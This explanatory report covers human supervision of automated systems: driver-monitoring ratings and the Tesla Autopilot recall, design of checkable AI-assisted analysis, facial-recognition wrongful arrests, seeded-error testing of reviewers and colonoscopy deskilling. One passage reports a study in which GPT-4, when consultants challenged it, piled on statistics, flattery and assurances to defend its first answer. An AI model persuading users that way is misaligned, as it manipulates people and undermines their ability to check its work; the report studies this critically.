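In the companion study, 29 volunteers drove a Volvo with Pilot Assist for four weeks. They ate, groomed themselves and used electronics more often with the system on than when driving unassisted. In two of the three groups, distraction was more common in the second half of the month. The third group drove after Volvo had updated the attention reminders. Their behaviour did not worsen, but they were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. IIHS had recruited this group differently, so the comparison cannot show what the update did. Both studies were small, and neither measured crashes.

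### Escalating, locking out and stopping

Alerts need to change form as they escalate, because a driver looking at their lap will not see an icon on the dashboard. IIHS wants systems to add a third kind of alert, such as a pulse of the brakes, or start an emergency slowdown before the 20-second mark. When a test driver looked away and held the foam block, Lexus's Teammate system gave visual and audible alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. Seven of the other systems did not give two kinds of alert in the first 15 seconds.

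If the driver still does not respond, IIHS wants the car to begin slowing within 35 seconds, call for help and refuse to restart the automation for the rest of the drive. The deadline is generous, since a car at 70 miles an hour travels about two-thirds of a mile in 35 seconds. Only General Motors' Super Cruise met all three requirements.

When the driver stops responding, the car should slow to a stop before locking the driver out of the system, because a system that switches off while the car is moving leaves it to someone who may be asleep. Stopping in a live motorway lane is itself dangerous, but pulling onto the hard shoulder requires the car to change lanes safely without supervision, which a Level 2 system may not be able to do.

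Lockouts mainly affect what drivers do next time. In the Tesla study, 16 warnings ended in a lockout, and 12 of those involved one driver, so some people apparently do not learn from being locked out. A carmaker could respond to repeated lockouts by withdrawing the feature for longer than one trip.

The driver also needs to know when the automation is off. According to Carscoops, Kyle Shanahan, the head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, told reporters in August 2026 that he thought his Tesla was steering when he bent down to pick up his phone. The automation was off, and the car veered into the oncoming lane and crashed. In the IIHS tests, Volvo's system switched itself off without an alert when the driver unbuckled the seat belt.

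IIHS rated one system acceptable overall, two marginal and 11 poor. The category scores in its full results show where the systems were weak.

| Number of systems, out of 14 | Good | Acceptable | Marginal | Poor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driver monitoring | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Attention reminders | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 |
| Emergency procedures | 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Use only with belts and crash-avoidance features on | 3 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

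At least one system did well in most categories, so better safeguards were technically possible. The ratings cover particular models, mostly from 2022 to 2024, and the Tesla software predated the recall described below. The ratings measure the quality of the safeguards and do not show that cars with better scores crash less.

### Where the system should refuse to work

Brown was using Autopilot outside its operational design domain, which is the set of roads and conditions that a driving system's maker intended it for. Tesla's manual recommended limited-access roads, which have no crossing traffic, because Autopilot could not reliably detect vehicles crossing its path. The highway near Williston had junctions, but Brown could still switch Autopilot on there.

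Autopilot already used satellite positioning and road data to identify the type of road, so the car could have blocked its use on roads it was not designed for. After the crash, Tesla made the timing of hands-off alerts depend on the type of road, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were clear. The NTSB recommended that Level 2 systems work only in the conditions they were designed for, because otherwise the risk of misuse remains.

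Such a limit is the driving equivalent of withholding advice where a tool is weak. It is more reliable than an alert because it does not depend on the driver's attention. Brown did not follow the manual's advice, and many drivers do not know what their system cannot detect, which weakens the objection that the driver remains in charge and can judge the road.

Blocking also has drawbacks. It removes help on some roads where the system would have worked, and the car must hand back control safely when a suitable road ends. Drivers may also take the system's availability as proof that it can handle the road. A block based only on maps would keep the system on if fog or sun glare developed during a trip, so the car must also detect when its cameras' view is poor.

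### Drivers who look and still do not act

A test-track experiment by Volvo Cars suggests that perfect gaze tracking would not solve the problem. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), drivers supervised a highly reliable system for 30 minutes while following another car. The lead car then swerved out of the lane, revealing a stationary obstacle that the drivers' own car would not avoid. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

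*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) describes the experiment in more detail. A safety driver in the back seat secretly operated the "automation" at speeds of up to 70 km/h, and the obstacle was either a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. Participants could see it briefly from about 11 seconds away, and then the car in front hid it until about three seconds before impact. All participants had learned beforehand that they must supervise and that the system could miss objects in the lane. They also got reminders if they looked away too often or for too long.

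Thirty of the drivers had to keep their hands on the wheel, and 46 did not. The rule did not affect how quickly they responded, and crash rates were similar in both groups. Crash rates were also similar for the bag and the inflatable car, so the drivers who crashed had not just decided that a bag was harmless. Almost all of these drivers (95%) said afterwards that they had expected the automation to act, despite instructions to the contrary.

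Participants were asked how far they had trusted the system only after the incident. Those who hit the inflatable car had a reason to say they had expected the system to brake, so the 95% may be too high. The track also had only one other vehicle on it, and participants may have felt that Volvo would not let them come to harm. Still, some drivers failed to act even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

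The result limits how much camera monitoring can help. Suppose that 72% of drivers who are looking at a hazard avoid it, as in the experiment, and that nobody who is looking away does. If a better camera system raised the share of drivers who are looking from 70% to 95%, the share who avoid the hazard would rise from 50% to 68%. Even if the system kept every driver looking, only 72% would avoid it.

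Cameras might still identify some of the drivers who will fail to act. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a later analysis of the half-hour before the incident. It linked crashing to looking ahead too little, staring fixedly at the centre of the road and responding slowly to reminders. Of the drivers who crashed, 70% had looked ahead too little. The analysis is based on only 21 crashes, and a carmaker would also need to know how many careful drivers would get alerts.

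Victor and colleagues conclude that designers can either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver is still driving. One way to make this clear is to let people steer within the lane without switching the system off. According to the IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, drivers with such systems are more inclined to take an active role. In the 2024 ratings, Super Cruise and both Tesla systems switched off when the driver steered.

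### Whether partial automation prevents crashes

These weaknesses would matter less if the automation prevented more crashes than inattention caused, but in 2026 IIHS found no such benefit. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian, who runs the institute's vehicle research, said of adaptive cruise control and lane centring, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology". She added that drivers are more likely to be distracted when they use it.

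The institute's president, David Harkey, sounded more hopeful in July when he told WTOP (2026) that partial automation systems "can also have a positive safety benefit", though he too worried about distraction. The two statements are compatible if Harkey meant that a benefit is possible and Jermakian meant that the crash data do not show one. WTOP's report gives no figures to support his remark, so her statement is the better guide to the evidence.

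Carmakers claim much more. Tesla said in 2017 that Autopilot "significantly increases safety", and has since called its more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, "a guardian angel". It publishes the number of miles its cars travel per crash with the automation on and compares this with a US average.

Comparing crash rates with the automation on and off can show a large benefit where none exists. In an invented example, drivers have 0.5 crashes per million miles on motorways and 2 on other roads, whether the automation is on or off. If 90% of automated miles but only 30% of manual miles are on motorways, the crash rate is 0.65 per million automated miles and 1.55 per million manual miles, so the automation appears to prevent 58% of crashes.

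The age of the cars also matters. The average vehicle on US roads is nearly 13 years old, and front crash prevention cuts front-to-rear collisions by half, according to Motor1. A new car with automatic emergency braking will do better than the average car even if nobody switches on its lane centring. A fair comparison would use the same model on the same kinds of road with the feature on and off. It would also count crashes in which the system switched off, or the driver took over, just before impact.

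Outsiders cannot make that comparison from public crash records. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, describe three deadly crashes in which Autopilot or FSD was reportedly engaged, and question how much the public can learn from heavily redacted federal records. Police reports often miss distraction too. IIHS matched nearly 17,000 crashes to phone data and found that drivers had used their phones in the half-minute before 7% to 8% of the crashes. Police had noted phone use in less than 1%.

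Some drivers use automation to make up for abilities they have lost. Carscoops cites a 72-year-old Tesla owner who sees poorly at night and believes her car saved a pedestrian. She may be right, but a driver who cannot see a pedestrian will not notice when the car fails to detect one.

### The Autopilot recall

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million US cars, nearly all those it had built with Autopilot. It acknowledged to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". A software update was meant to strengthen the controls and show drivers more clearly which mode the car was in.

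NHTSA investigated Autopilot for more than two years and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it concluded that Autopilot's weak driver engagement system did not suit the feature's permissive operation, leaving a "critical safety gap", according to Carrier Management (2024).

NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the update had worked. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes of updated cars and notes that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. In tests with the cabin camera covered, NHTSA found no difference in when the warnings started before and after the update, according to PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024).

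That test is stronger evidence than the crash count. Twenty crashes among two million cars can't show whether crashes became rarer, because the number of miles driven on Autopilot is missing. But if covering the camera doesn't change the warnings, the update did nothing for drivers who deliberately block the camera.

By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). That figure does not show whether the remedy keeps drivers attentive, and NHTSA appears not to have announced a conclusion on that by November 2026.

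NHTSA is separately investigating how FSD performs in sun glare, fog and airborne dust. In March 2026 the agency upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, a stage that typically precedes a potential recall, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*. Nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's public page are fully redacted or are Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

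### UN Regulation 171 and hands-free driving

Outside the United States, many countries require approval before a carmaker can sell such a system. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets out the conditions for Level 2 systems. Its introduction notes that the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and supervise it less. The car must therefore check that the driver's hands are on the wheel, their eyes are on the road, or both. It must give distinct warnings if the driver disengages and come to a complete stop if they do not respond. Under the regulation, carmakers should also prevent reasonably foreseeable misuse and avoid misleading terms in marketing.

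It acknowledges that driver monitoring cannot yet directly assess "cognitive disengagement", which is what Victor and colleagues observed. A system can therefore meet the monitoring requirement even if its drivers watch the obstacle and wait for the car to brake. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, also scores driver engagement when it grades assisted-driving systems.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's FSD under the regulation in April 2026, after 18 months and 1.6 million kilometres of European driving. Popa reports that drivers must pass a tutorial and a quiz before they can switch FSD on. The safety assessment is confidential at Tesla's request, so outside researchers cannot check how RDW judged the driver monitoring.

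In November the Dutch regulator RDW approved a Tesla update with stricter driver monitoring, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*. Warnings come earlier, distraction during a manoeuvre counts as a full violation, and drivers must keep their hands on the wheel above 130 km/h. Ten other countries have recognised the Dutch approval.

International rules are becoming more permissive about hands-off driving. In January 2026, a UN working party endorsed hands-off driving on motorways and overtaking that the car begins without the driver's confirmation, according to ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs shows that Norway welcomed the draft's improved monitoring but objected that the extensions may bring these systems too close to automated driving. An April proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs'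 *UN R171* (2026), would let cars stop prompting drivers to hold the wheel on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h.

Dropping the hands-on requirement could do harm, even though hands on the wheel made no difference in the Volvo experiment. That experiment tested one kind of hazard on a track, with attention reminders for everyone. In the simulated bend, drivers lost time getting their hands back to the wheel. A hands-free system therefore needs better gaze monitoring than a hands-on system, and more time for the driver to take over.

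US drivers have been able to use Tesla's FSD with their hands off the wheel at any speed since 2024, when the company switched to monitoring them by cabin camera. General Motors and Ford restrict their hands-free systems to roads they have approved in advance. Rivian plans a hands-free system that would work on any well-marked street, with the driver still responsible. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, has said that the company would in effect allow drivers to text while FSD drives, and later that it depends on the road situation. Texting at the wheel is illegal in 49 states, and NHTSA has asked Tesla to explain Musk's claim.

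Popa reports that in September 2026, NBC News found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or distracted at the wheel. The videos are not evidence of how common this is, but one owner who sleeps while Full Self-Driving (FSD) is on said, "As it's gotten better, the taboo has fallen away". Raja Krishnamoorthi, a US congressman, asked regulators whether the camera that monitors the driver still works when the driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. Drowsy drivers are poor supervisors, so a safer message would tell them to pull over and rest.

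## Making AI-assisted analysis easy to check

Unlike drivers, analysts have time to check, but they may never learn that they made a mistake. A bank that turns down a sound borrower because of a faulty summary never sees the profit it gave up, and a ministry rarely finds out how well a rejected policy would have worked. Intelligence, police, legal, financial and policy analysts produce judgements or documents whose errors can surface years later or not at all. With so little feedback, an analyst can go on checking too little for a whole career. Designers can't change this lack of feedback, but they can make each check quicker and more likely to find an error.

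### Fluent text and the cost of checking it

A person's rough draft often shows where the writer was unsure, through a gap, a query in the margin or a clumsy sentence. A language model produces well-sourced statements and guesses in the same confident prose, so readers can't tell from the wording which claims to check. Stein adds that people without expertise may take fluency as a sign of reliability.

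Checking every claim can take more time than the tool saves. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write a report alone and two hours with an AI tool, and the report makes 80 factual claims. If finding and reading the source of each claim takes eight minutes, checking all 80 takes 10 hours and 40 minutes, so using the tool takes longer than writing the report alone. The tool saves time only if each check takes less than six minutes. But if 2% of the claims are wrong, independently of one another, an unchecked report has an 80% chance of containing at least one error.

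A 2023 experiment shows how good a wrong analysis can look. Researchers gave business tasks to 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom could use GPT-4. On 18 tasks that suited the model, such as proposing a new shoe for a neglected market, consultants with GPT-4 worked over 25% faster and produced work that graders rated over 30% better. The researchers also chose a strategy case with one correct recommendation because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right. They finished 7 to 12 minutes sooner than consultants without it, and graders found their recommendations more coherent.

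Some of the consultants had also received an overview of how to use GPT-4, but they did no better on the case. Their success rate was 24.5 points below that of unaided consultants, compared with 13.9 points below for those who had GPT-4 without the overview.

The researchers later had footwear designers grade the shoe ideas again, and the consultants with GPT-4 still scored higher, which supports the finding about tasks that suit the model. The harmful result comes from one case and a 2023 model, and a newer model may well solve that case. The difficulty the consultants faced is likely to last, since nothing in GPT-4's answers showed that this task was unlike the other 18.

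Users who question a chatbot to test its answer may only get more arguments for it. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of 72 BCG consultants who used GPT-4 to decide which of a fictitious company's clothing brands deserved investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts. When consultants asked for justification or pointed out a problem, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics in favour of its first answer. If they persisted, it added apologies, flattery and assurances, but still recommended the same brand.

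The education writer Stephen Downes objects that the study used an old model and that the case may have no correct answer. He also points out that a student might defend a reasonable analysis against a professor in much the same way. The model's age limits how far the study's findings apply to current systems. However, analysts should still check a claim against its source, outside the chat, because a model's reply to a challenge is not evidence about the brands, whether it gives in or argues back.

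### Knowing about AI and knowing the task

Analysts who understand AI might need less help from the interface. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how knowledge of AI affects people's use of advice in a national-security task. They showed 9,000 adults in nine countries partly obscured pictures of aircraft, each for ten seconds or less. Participants used the shape of the wings and tail to decide whether each aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

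The probability that people changed their answer after AI advice was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

This curve is weak evidence for training analysts in AI. It shows how often people switched, and since the advice was right or wrong at random, people who switch less also reject more good advice. Few participants scored high, too. Three quarters scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both questions about AI correctly.

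Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier pictures, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, cadets had an 8.3% probability of switching to a wrong AI recommendation, compared with 18.2% for the others. (The paper's headline figures are 3.9% and 9.0%, apparently because they also count the rounds in which the AI was right.)

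The cadets also paid more attention than the comparison group to how well tested their adviser was. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser had supposedly been tested extensively as when it was still in training. The comparison group changed their answers about equally often in both cases.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the cadets' better judgement, but acknowledge they can't prove it. The cadets took the survey in 2025, while the comparison group took it in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% correct in the practice rounds, against 52% for the comparison group, which was hardly better than guessing. Adjusting for practice scores and AI background did not remove the gap between the groups, and neither factor predicted who would follow wrong advice.

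Neither group was made up of working analysts, and the task was unusually easy to check. Participants had a guide listing the three features to compare, and on the easier pictures all three were at least partly visible. Analysts checking a 40-page assessment have no such guide, but the tool's designer can still apply the finding about testing by telling them how often the tool has been right on the kind of question they are asking.

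### Putting the evidence beside the claim

Links to sources help only if people open them, and in earlier studies of AI answers with external links, only 10% to 28% did. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, put the evidence inside the tool instead. They asked 208 online workers to assess an AI system's verdicts on eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each verdict came with a certainty score and two documents that opened on the same screen with a click. Participants had five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

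In this design, 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, and only three people opened none. Participants cited the evidence as a basis for their decisions more often than the AI's verdict, certainty or explanation. When Warren and colleagues tried an earlier version that had no time limit and only asked people to judge whether each claim was true, the testers became so absorbed in the documents that they tended to ignore the AI.

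Adding a written explanation to the AI's verdict and score reduced the share of participants who opened all the documents from 83% to between 55% and 57%. The explanations did not significantly change how often people used the AI's verdicts, whether those verdicts were right or wrong. Some participants treated the explanations as summaries of the evidence, while others compared them with the evidence and found errors.

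Participants still used 36% of the wrong verdicts and 73% of the right ones. Half of the verdicts were wrong, a much higher share than in normal use. If the same rates held for a tool that is wrong in 5% of 1,000 claims, people would accept 18 of the 50 wrong verdicts and send 284 claims for more research. Only 32 of those 284 verdicts would be wrong, so a busy team might soon stop doing the extra research. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment doesn't show how many more wrong verdicts people would have accepted without them.

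People also judged the documents by appearance. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources to keep participants from favouring familiar ones, but some participants then took statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. An interface for analysts should therefore show who wrote each document and when, because a statistic from an unknown source is weak evidence.

### When the next step repeats the match

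A check can also fail because it uses the same information as the tool. In 2018 a man stole watches from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police ran a blurry still from the security video through facial recognition software, which compares a face with a large collection of photographs and returns the most similar ones. The results included an old driving-licence photo of Robert Williams. The report sent to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that the match was only an investigative lead and not probable cause for arrest.

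Detroit police then put Williams's photo in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not seen the theft itself. She picked Williams, and in January 2020 police arrested him in front of his family and held him for about 30 hours. The case appeared to have two pieces of evidence, the match and the identification, but both came from comparing the same video with a photo of Williams.

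Even a real eyewitness can confirm a false facial recognition match. The software looks for people who resemble the person in the video, so a witness is especially likely to misidentify an innocent person the software finds. In February 2023, Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed. Facial recognition had suggested her, and the victim had picked her photo from a lineup.

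As a hypothetical example, suppose the software's suggestion is right half the time and witnesses pick the real culprit from a lineup 60% of the time. If they would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a pick raises the probability of guilt from 50% to 86%. If they would pick an innocent suspect who looks like the culprit 50% of the time, a pick raises it only to 55%.

Phone records could give the investigator much more information. Suppose they would place the culprit at the scene 80% of the time and an innocent suspect 2% of the time. Finding the suspect's phone there would raise the probability that the suspect is the culprit from 50% to 98%, while finding no sign of it would lower the probability to 17%. Investigators should ask of each new step how likely they would be to get the same result if the match were wrong. If the result would be almost as likely as with a correct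 match, the step adds almost no evidence, even if it looks official in the file.

Detroit adopted rules that reflect this reasoning in its June 2024 settlement with Williams. Police there may not arrest someone solely because of a facial recognition result or a lineup that directly follows one. They must also have independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before holding such a lineup. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit earlier cases in which police had used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

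The ban on arresting people for a match alone would not have protected Williams or Woodruff, because in both cases police also had an identification. The restriction on lineups covers such cases, but it depends on what an officer accepts as independent evidence. A record showing that the suspect once lived near the shop is separate from the video, but it would fit many innocent people, and an officer who already believes the match may give it too much weight.

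Analysts who work with text can mistake repetition for independent confirmation. Three news articles that repeat one press release amount to one source. A second chatbot that retrieves the same web page as the first adds little new evidence, and an agency that cites another agency's assessment may be indirectly citing its own earlier report.

### Checks to build into the document

The easiest check to run is a program that looks up every cited work in a catalogue and searches its text for any quoted words. It would probably have caught the invented references and the made-up quotation in Deloitte's report on welfare compliance, and it would spare some lawyers the sanctions that courts impose for invented citations. The program needs access to the full text, which paywalls and classified archives may prevent. It also does not detect when a real source fails to support the claim. If the interface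 shows a green tick marked "verified", a reader may skip the more important step of checking that the source supports the claim, so "This source exists" is a safer label.

A claim can mislead even when its source is real. Warren and colleagues used the claim that a windmill could spin until it fell apart without ever generating the energy invested in building it. The source said that this could happen to a badly placed windmill, but that one on a good site could generate that much energy in three years or less. A program that checks only whether the source exists would pass this claim, and so might a reader who sees only the half-sentence about bad sites.

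A link should therefore open the exact passage beside the claim, with the surrounding paragraphs visible. If this cuts each check from eight minutes to two, checking all 80 claims in the earlier example takes 2 hours and 40 minutes, and the tool still saves more than five of the original ten hours. The link can't show whether the source is wrong or out of date. It also can't reveal evidence that the tool left out, because links are attached only to claims the tool included.

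The interface can also separate what a source states from what the tool infers. In "exports fell 12% because of the sanctions", the 12% may come from a trade ministry and the cause from the model. If the interface shows the figure on one line with a link to its source, and the cause on another line marked as an inference, readers can easily see which part is weaker. However, if the same model writes the text and assigns the labels, it can mislabel a guess as a fact. A reviewer should open some of the links on supposed facts to check whether the passages fully support the claims. Even accurate labels will not reveal a biased selection of facts.

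To find omissions, a second analyst can answer the main question from the original material without seeing the AI's output or the first analyst's conclusion. They should not use the same AI tool, or they may repeat its mistake. Where the two answers differ, the team knows where to look, as the quiz players did when an AI disagreed with them. The second analyst will still miss an error in a source that both analysts use. Having a colleague read the finished draft is a much weaker check, because the draft influences what they expect to find. A second analysis takes a lot of work, so a team may reserve it for the one or two judgements on which the decision depends.

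For the remaining claims, the team can decide what to check by how much harm an error would do. If 2% of claims are wrong and checks find 80% of errors, an eight-minute check is worthwhile only if an error would do more harm than losing about eight hours of work. For a two-minute check, the threshold is about two hours. Suppose that 15 claims in the 80-claim report could change the conclusion. The analyst might spend ten minutes on each of these, reading the surrounding text and looking for contrary evidence, and two minutes on each of ten others chosen at random. These checks take 2 hours and 50 minutes. If a second analyst spends three hours on the main judgement, the whole process still saves just over two hours compared with writing the report unaided.

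Someone who understands the decision should choose the 15 claims, because a tool that has misunderstood the question may also misjudge which facts matter. If one of the other 65 claims in a report is wrong, the small random sample gives the analyst only about a 12% chance of finding it. Over 50 such reports, though, the team would check 500 of these claims, enough to estimate how often the tool gets them wrong and to notice if that is more often than the team assumed.

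## Running the tool after release

A running count of errors, like the one those 50 reports would give, is useful for any tool after release, because the tool's error rate, its users and their workload keep changing. The hospital, fleet or agency that runs the tool has to monitor all three. It also has to give reviewers enough time to check the tool's output, since measuring how well they check is pointless if they have no chance to do it.

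### Setting a caseload that people can check

The largest number of cases a reviewer can check in a shift is

*N* = *A* ÷ *m*,

where *A* is the time left for reviewing after breaks, interruptions and other duties, and *m* is the average time a proper check takes, including occasional corrections. An organisation can measure *m* in a seeded-error test by timing the people who catch most of the errors. It should include their times on correct outputs, because a reviewer who finds an error may stop there, while a check that finds nothing has to cover the whole case.

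In an invented example, a hospital's AI tool drafts 480 discharge summaries a day. Each reviewer works a six-hour shift and loses a fifth of it to interruptions, which leaves 288 minutes for checking. If a proper check takes six minutes, a reviewer can check 48 summaries and the hospital needs ten reviewers. If it employs four, each has 2 minutes and 24 seconds per summary.

Those four reviewers could instead check 192 summaries properly and leave 288 unchecked. If a proper check finds 80% of errors, they would catch 32% of all errors. A hurried check of all 480 would catch more only if it found more than 32% of errors, which is unlikely if opening the record and reading the summary takes two minutes. The hospital could also reserve the proper checks for patients whom an error would harm most. But it would have to tell the doctors who receive the other summaries that nobody has checked them.

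The limit has to hold in the busiest hour as well as on average. Ten reviewers can check 80 summaries an hour. If 120 arrive between four and five o'clock, the hospital should let 40 wait or call in more reviewers, because people who see a queue growing will shorten their checks.

Limits on how long people work without a break are a poor substitute for a limit on the number of cases. EU rules stop airport security officers from reviewing X-ray images for more than 20 minutes at a time. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) tested this limit in a simulated screening task and found no fall in performance over 60 minutes, with or without breaks. But Mackworth's observers got worse within their first hour, so the effect of time probably depends on the task. An organisation can check for this effect by comparing its own catch rates early and late in a shift.

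### False threats in real baggage

Many airports already use seeded errors in live work. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, a method called threat image projection. In *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) describe the messages that show screeners whether they spotted the projected threat, failed to spot it in time, or reported a threat in a bag without a projection.

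The machine also records the share of projected threats that each screener finds. If that share is too low, EU rules at many airports require the screener to retrain and pass a test before returning to work, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022).

Projection may also improve detection directly by making threats seem less rare. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of ordinary trials contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra trials with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and showed students the T afterwards, the students found a larger share of the Ts in the ordinary trials. They did not report more Ts that weren't there.

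The benefit depended on which targets the researchers seeded. In a second experiment, students searched for both T and O. When every seeded trial contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other. In another experiment, one letter appeared in 80% of the seeded trials, and detection of that letter in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could be due to chance. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes that resembled the letter they had seen most often in seeded trials, which may explain the difference. A hospital that seeds only wrong doses should therefore not expect its staff to get better at noticing a missing allergy.

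Letters on a screen are very different from baggage, but Becker and colleagues also cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted projection compared with airports that had not. The system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't tell how large the gain is or how long it lasts.

Screeners can also learn to recognise the projections. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 projected images from their own airport. About a third of the images looked wrong, for example because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay on top of a small purse, where no attacker would hide it. This was true of 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected into bags. Screeners at this airport found 88% of projected threats on average, but they may catch a smaller share of real ones.

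### Seeding errors without harming anyone

Projection is safe because the threat is not real. If a screener misses a projected gun, the passenger still boards without a gun. Deliberately inserting a wrong dose into an AI tool's advice about a real patient could harm the patient, because the physician may accept the dose and prescribe it before anyone steps in.

The safest way to test reviewers is to put finished cases with known answers, such as old benefits claims, into their ordinary queue under invented names. The software reveals that a case was a test as soon as the reviewer decides it, and a separate safeguard stops any prescription, payment or letter from leaving the system. The organisation should keep test cases out of its statistics and the tool's training data, and pause them during emergencies. It should tell staff that it uses test cases, without identifying them in advance.

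The advice needs to be correct in some of these old cases. If it were always wrong, staff who recognised an old case by its out-of-date form would know to reject the advice.

As in tests before release, the most realistic wrong advice comes from the tool's own past mistakes. The organisation can check whether the test cases look realistic by asking a few reviewers to pick them out from a mix of test and real cases. If the reviewers do much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably higher than the real one.

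Testing drivers by making the car steer wrongly to see whether they notice is too dangerous on public roads. Fleet operators have to run such tests in a simulator or on a closed track. On the road, they can monitor where drivers look and how quickly they respond to alerts.

### How many seeded cases a month

If the discharge-summary reviewers catch 60% of errors when the tool is new, the hospital may want to know promptly if this falls to 40%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of noticing the fall within a month, the number of wrong-advice cases it needs is

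*n* = [1.645 × √(*k*₀(1 − *k*₀)) + 0.84 × √(*k*₁(1 − *k*₁))]² ÷ (*k*₀ − *k*₁)²,

where *k*₀ is the starting catch rate and *k*₁ the lower one. The result is about 37. The formula differs from the one for comparing two interfaces because the hospital already knows its starting rate and is looking only for a fall.

The hospital could seed 40 wrong summaries a month and investigate if reviewers catch 18 or fewer. If the catch rate is still 60%, reviewers will catch that few by chance in about 4% of months, or once every two years. If the rate has fallen to 40%, the hospital has a 79% chance of noticing in the first month and a 96% chance within two. Noticing a smaller fall, from 60% to 50%, would take about 150 wrong summaries a month.

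Forty cases are enough to judge the team but not its individual members. Each of the ten reviewers would see four, and someone who catches 60% of errors has about an 18% chance of missing at least three of them. Nearly two reviewers a month would look careless through bad luck alone. The hospital should combine each reviewer's results over many months before judging them.

Reviewing the 40 seeded cases takes about four hours a month, or eight if the hospital adds an equal number of cases with correct advice. If the tool is wrong 3% of the time, finding 40 real errors would require rechecking about 1,333 summaries, which would take 133 hours. The hospital still needs to recheck a smaller random sample, because seeded cases don't measure the tool's real error rate.

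Making errors seem more common would take many more seeded cases. In Becker's first experiment, the seeded trials raised the share of trials with a target from 10% to 25%. To raise the share of wrong summaries by the same factor, from 3% to 7.5%, the hospital would have to add about 470 wrong ones to the 9,600 its staff review in a 20-day month. Reviewing these would take 47 hours, or about 5% of the reviewers' time, and nobody has shown that the benefit seen in the experiment would carry over to this work.

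### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Even a team that supervises its tool well may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025). They studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, then used it only on some days.

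Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex.

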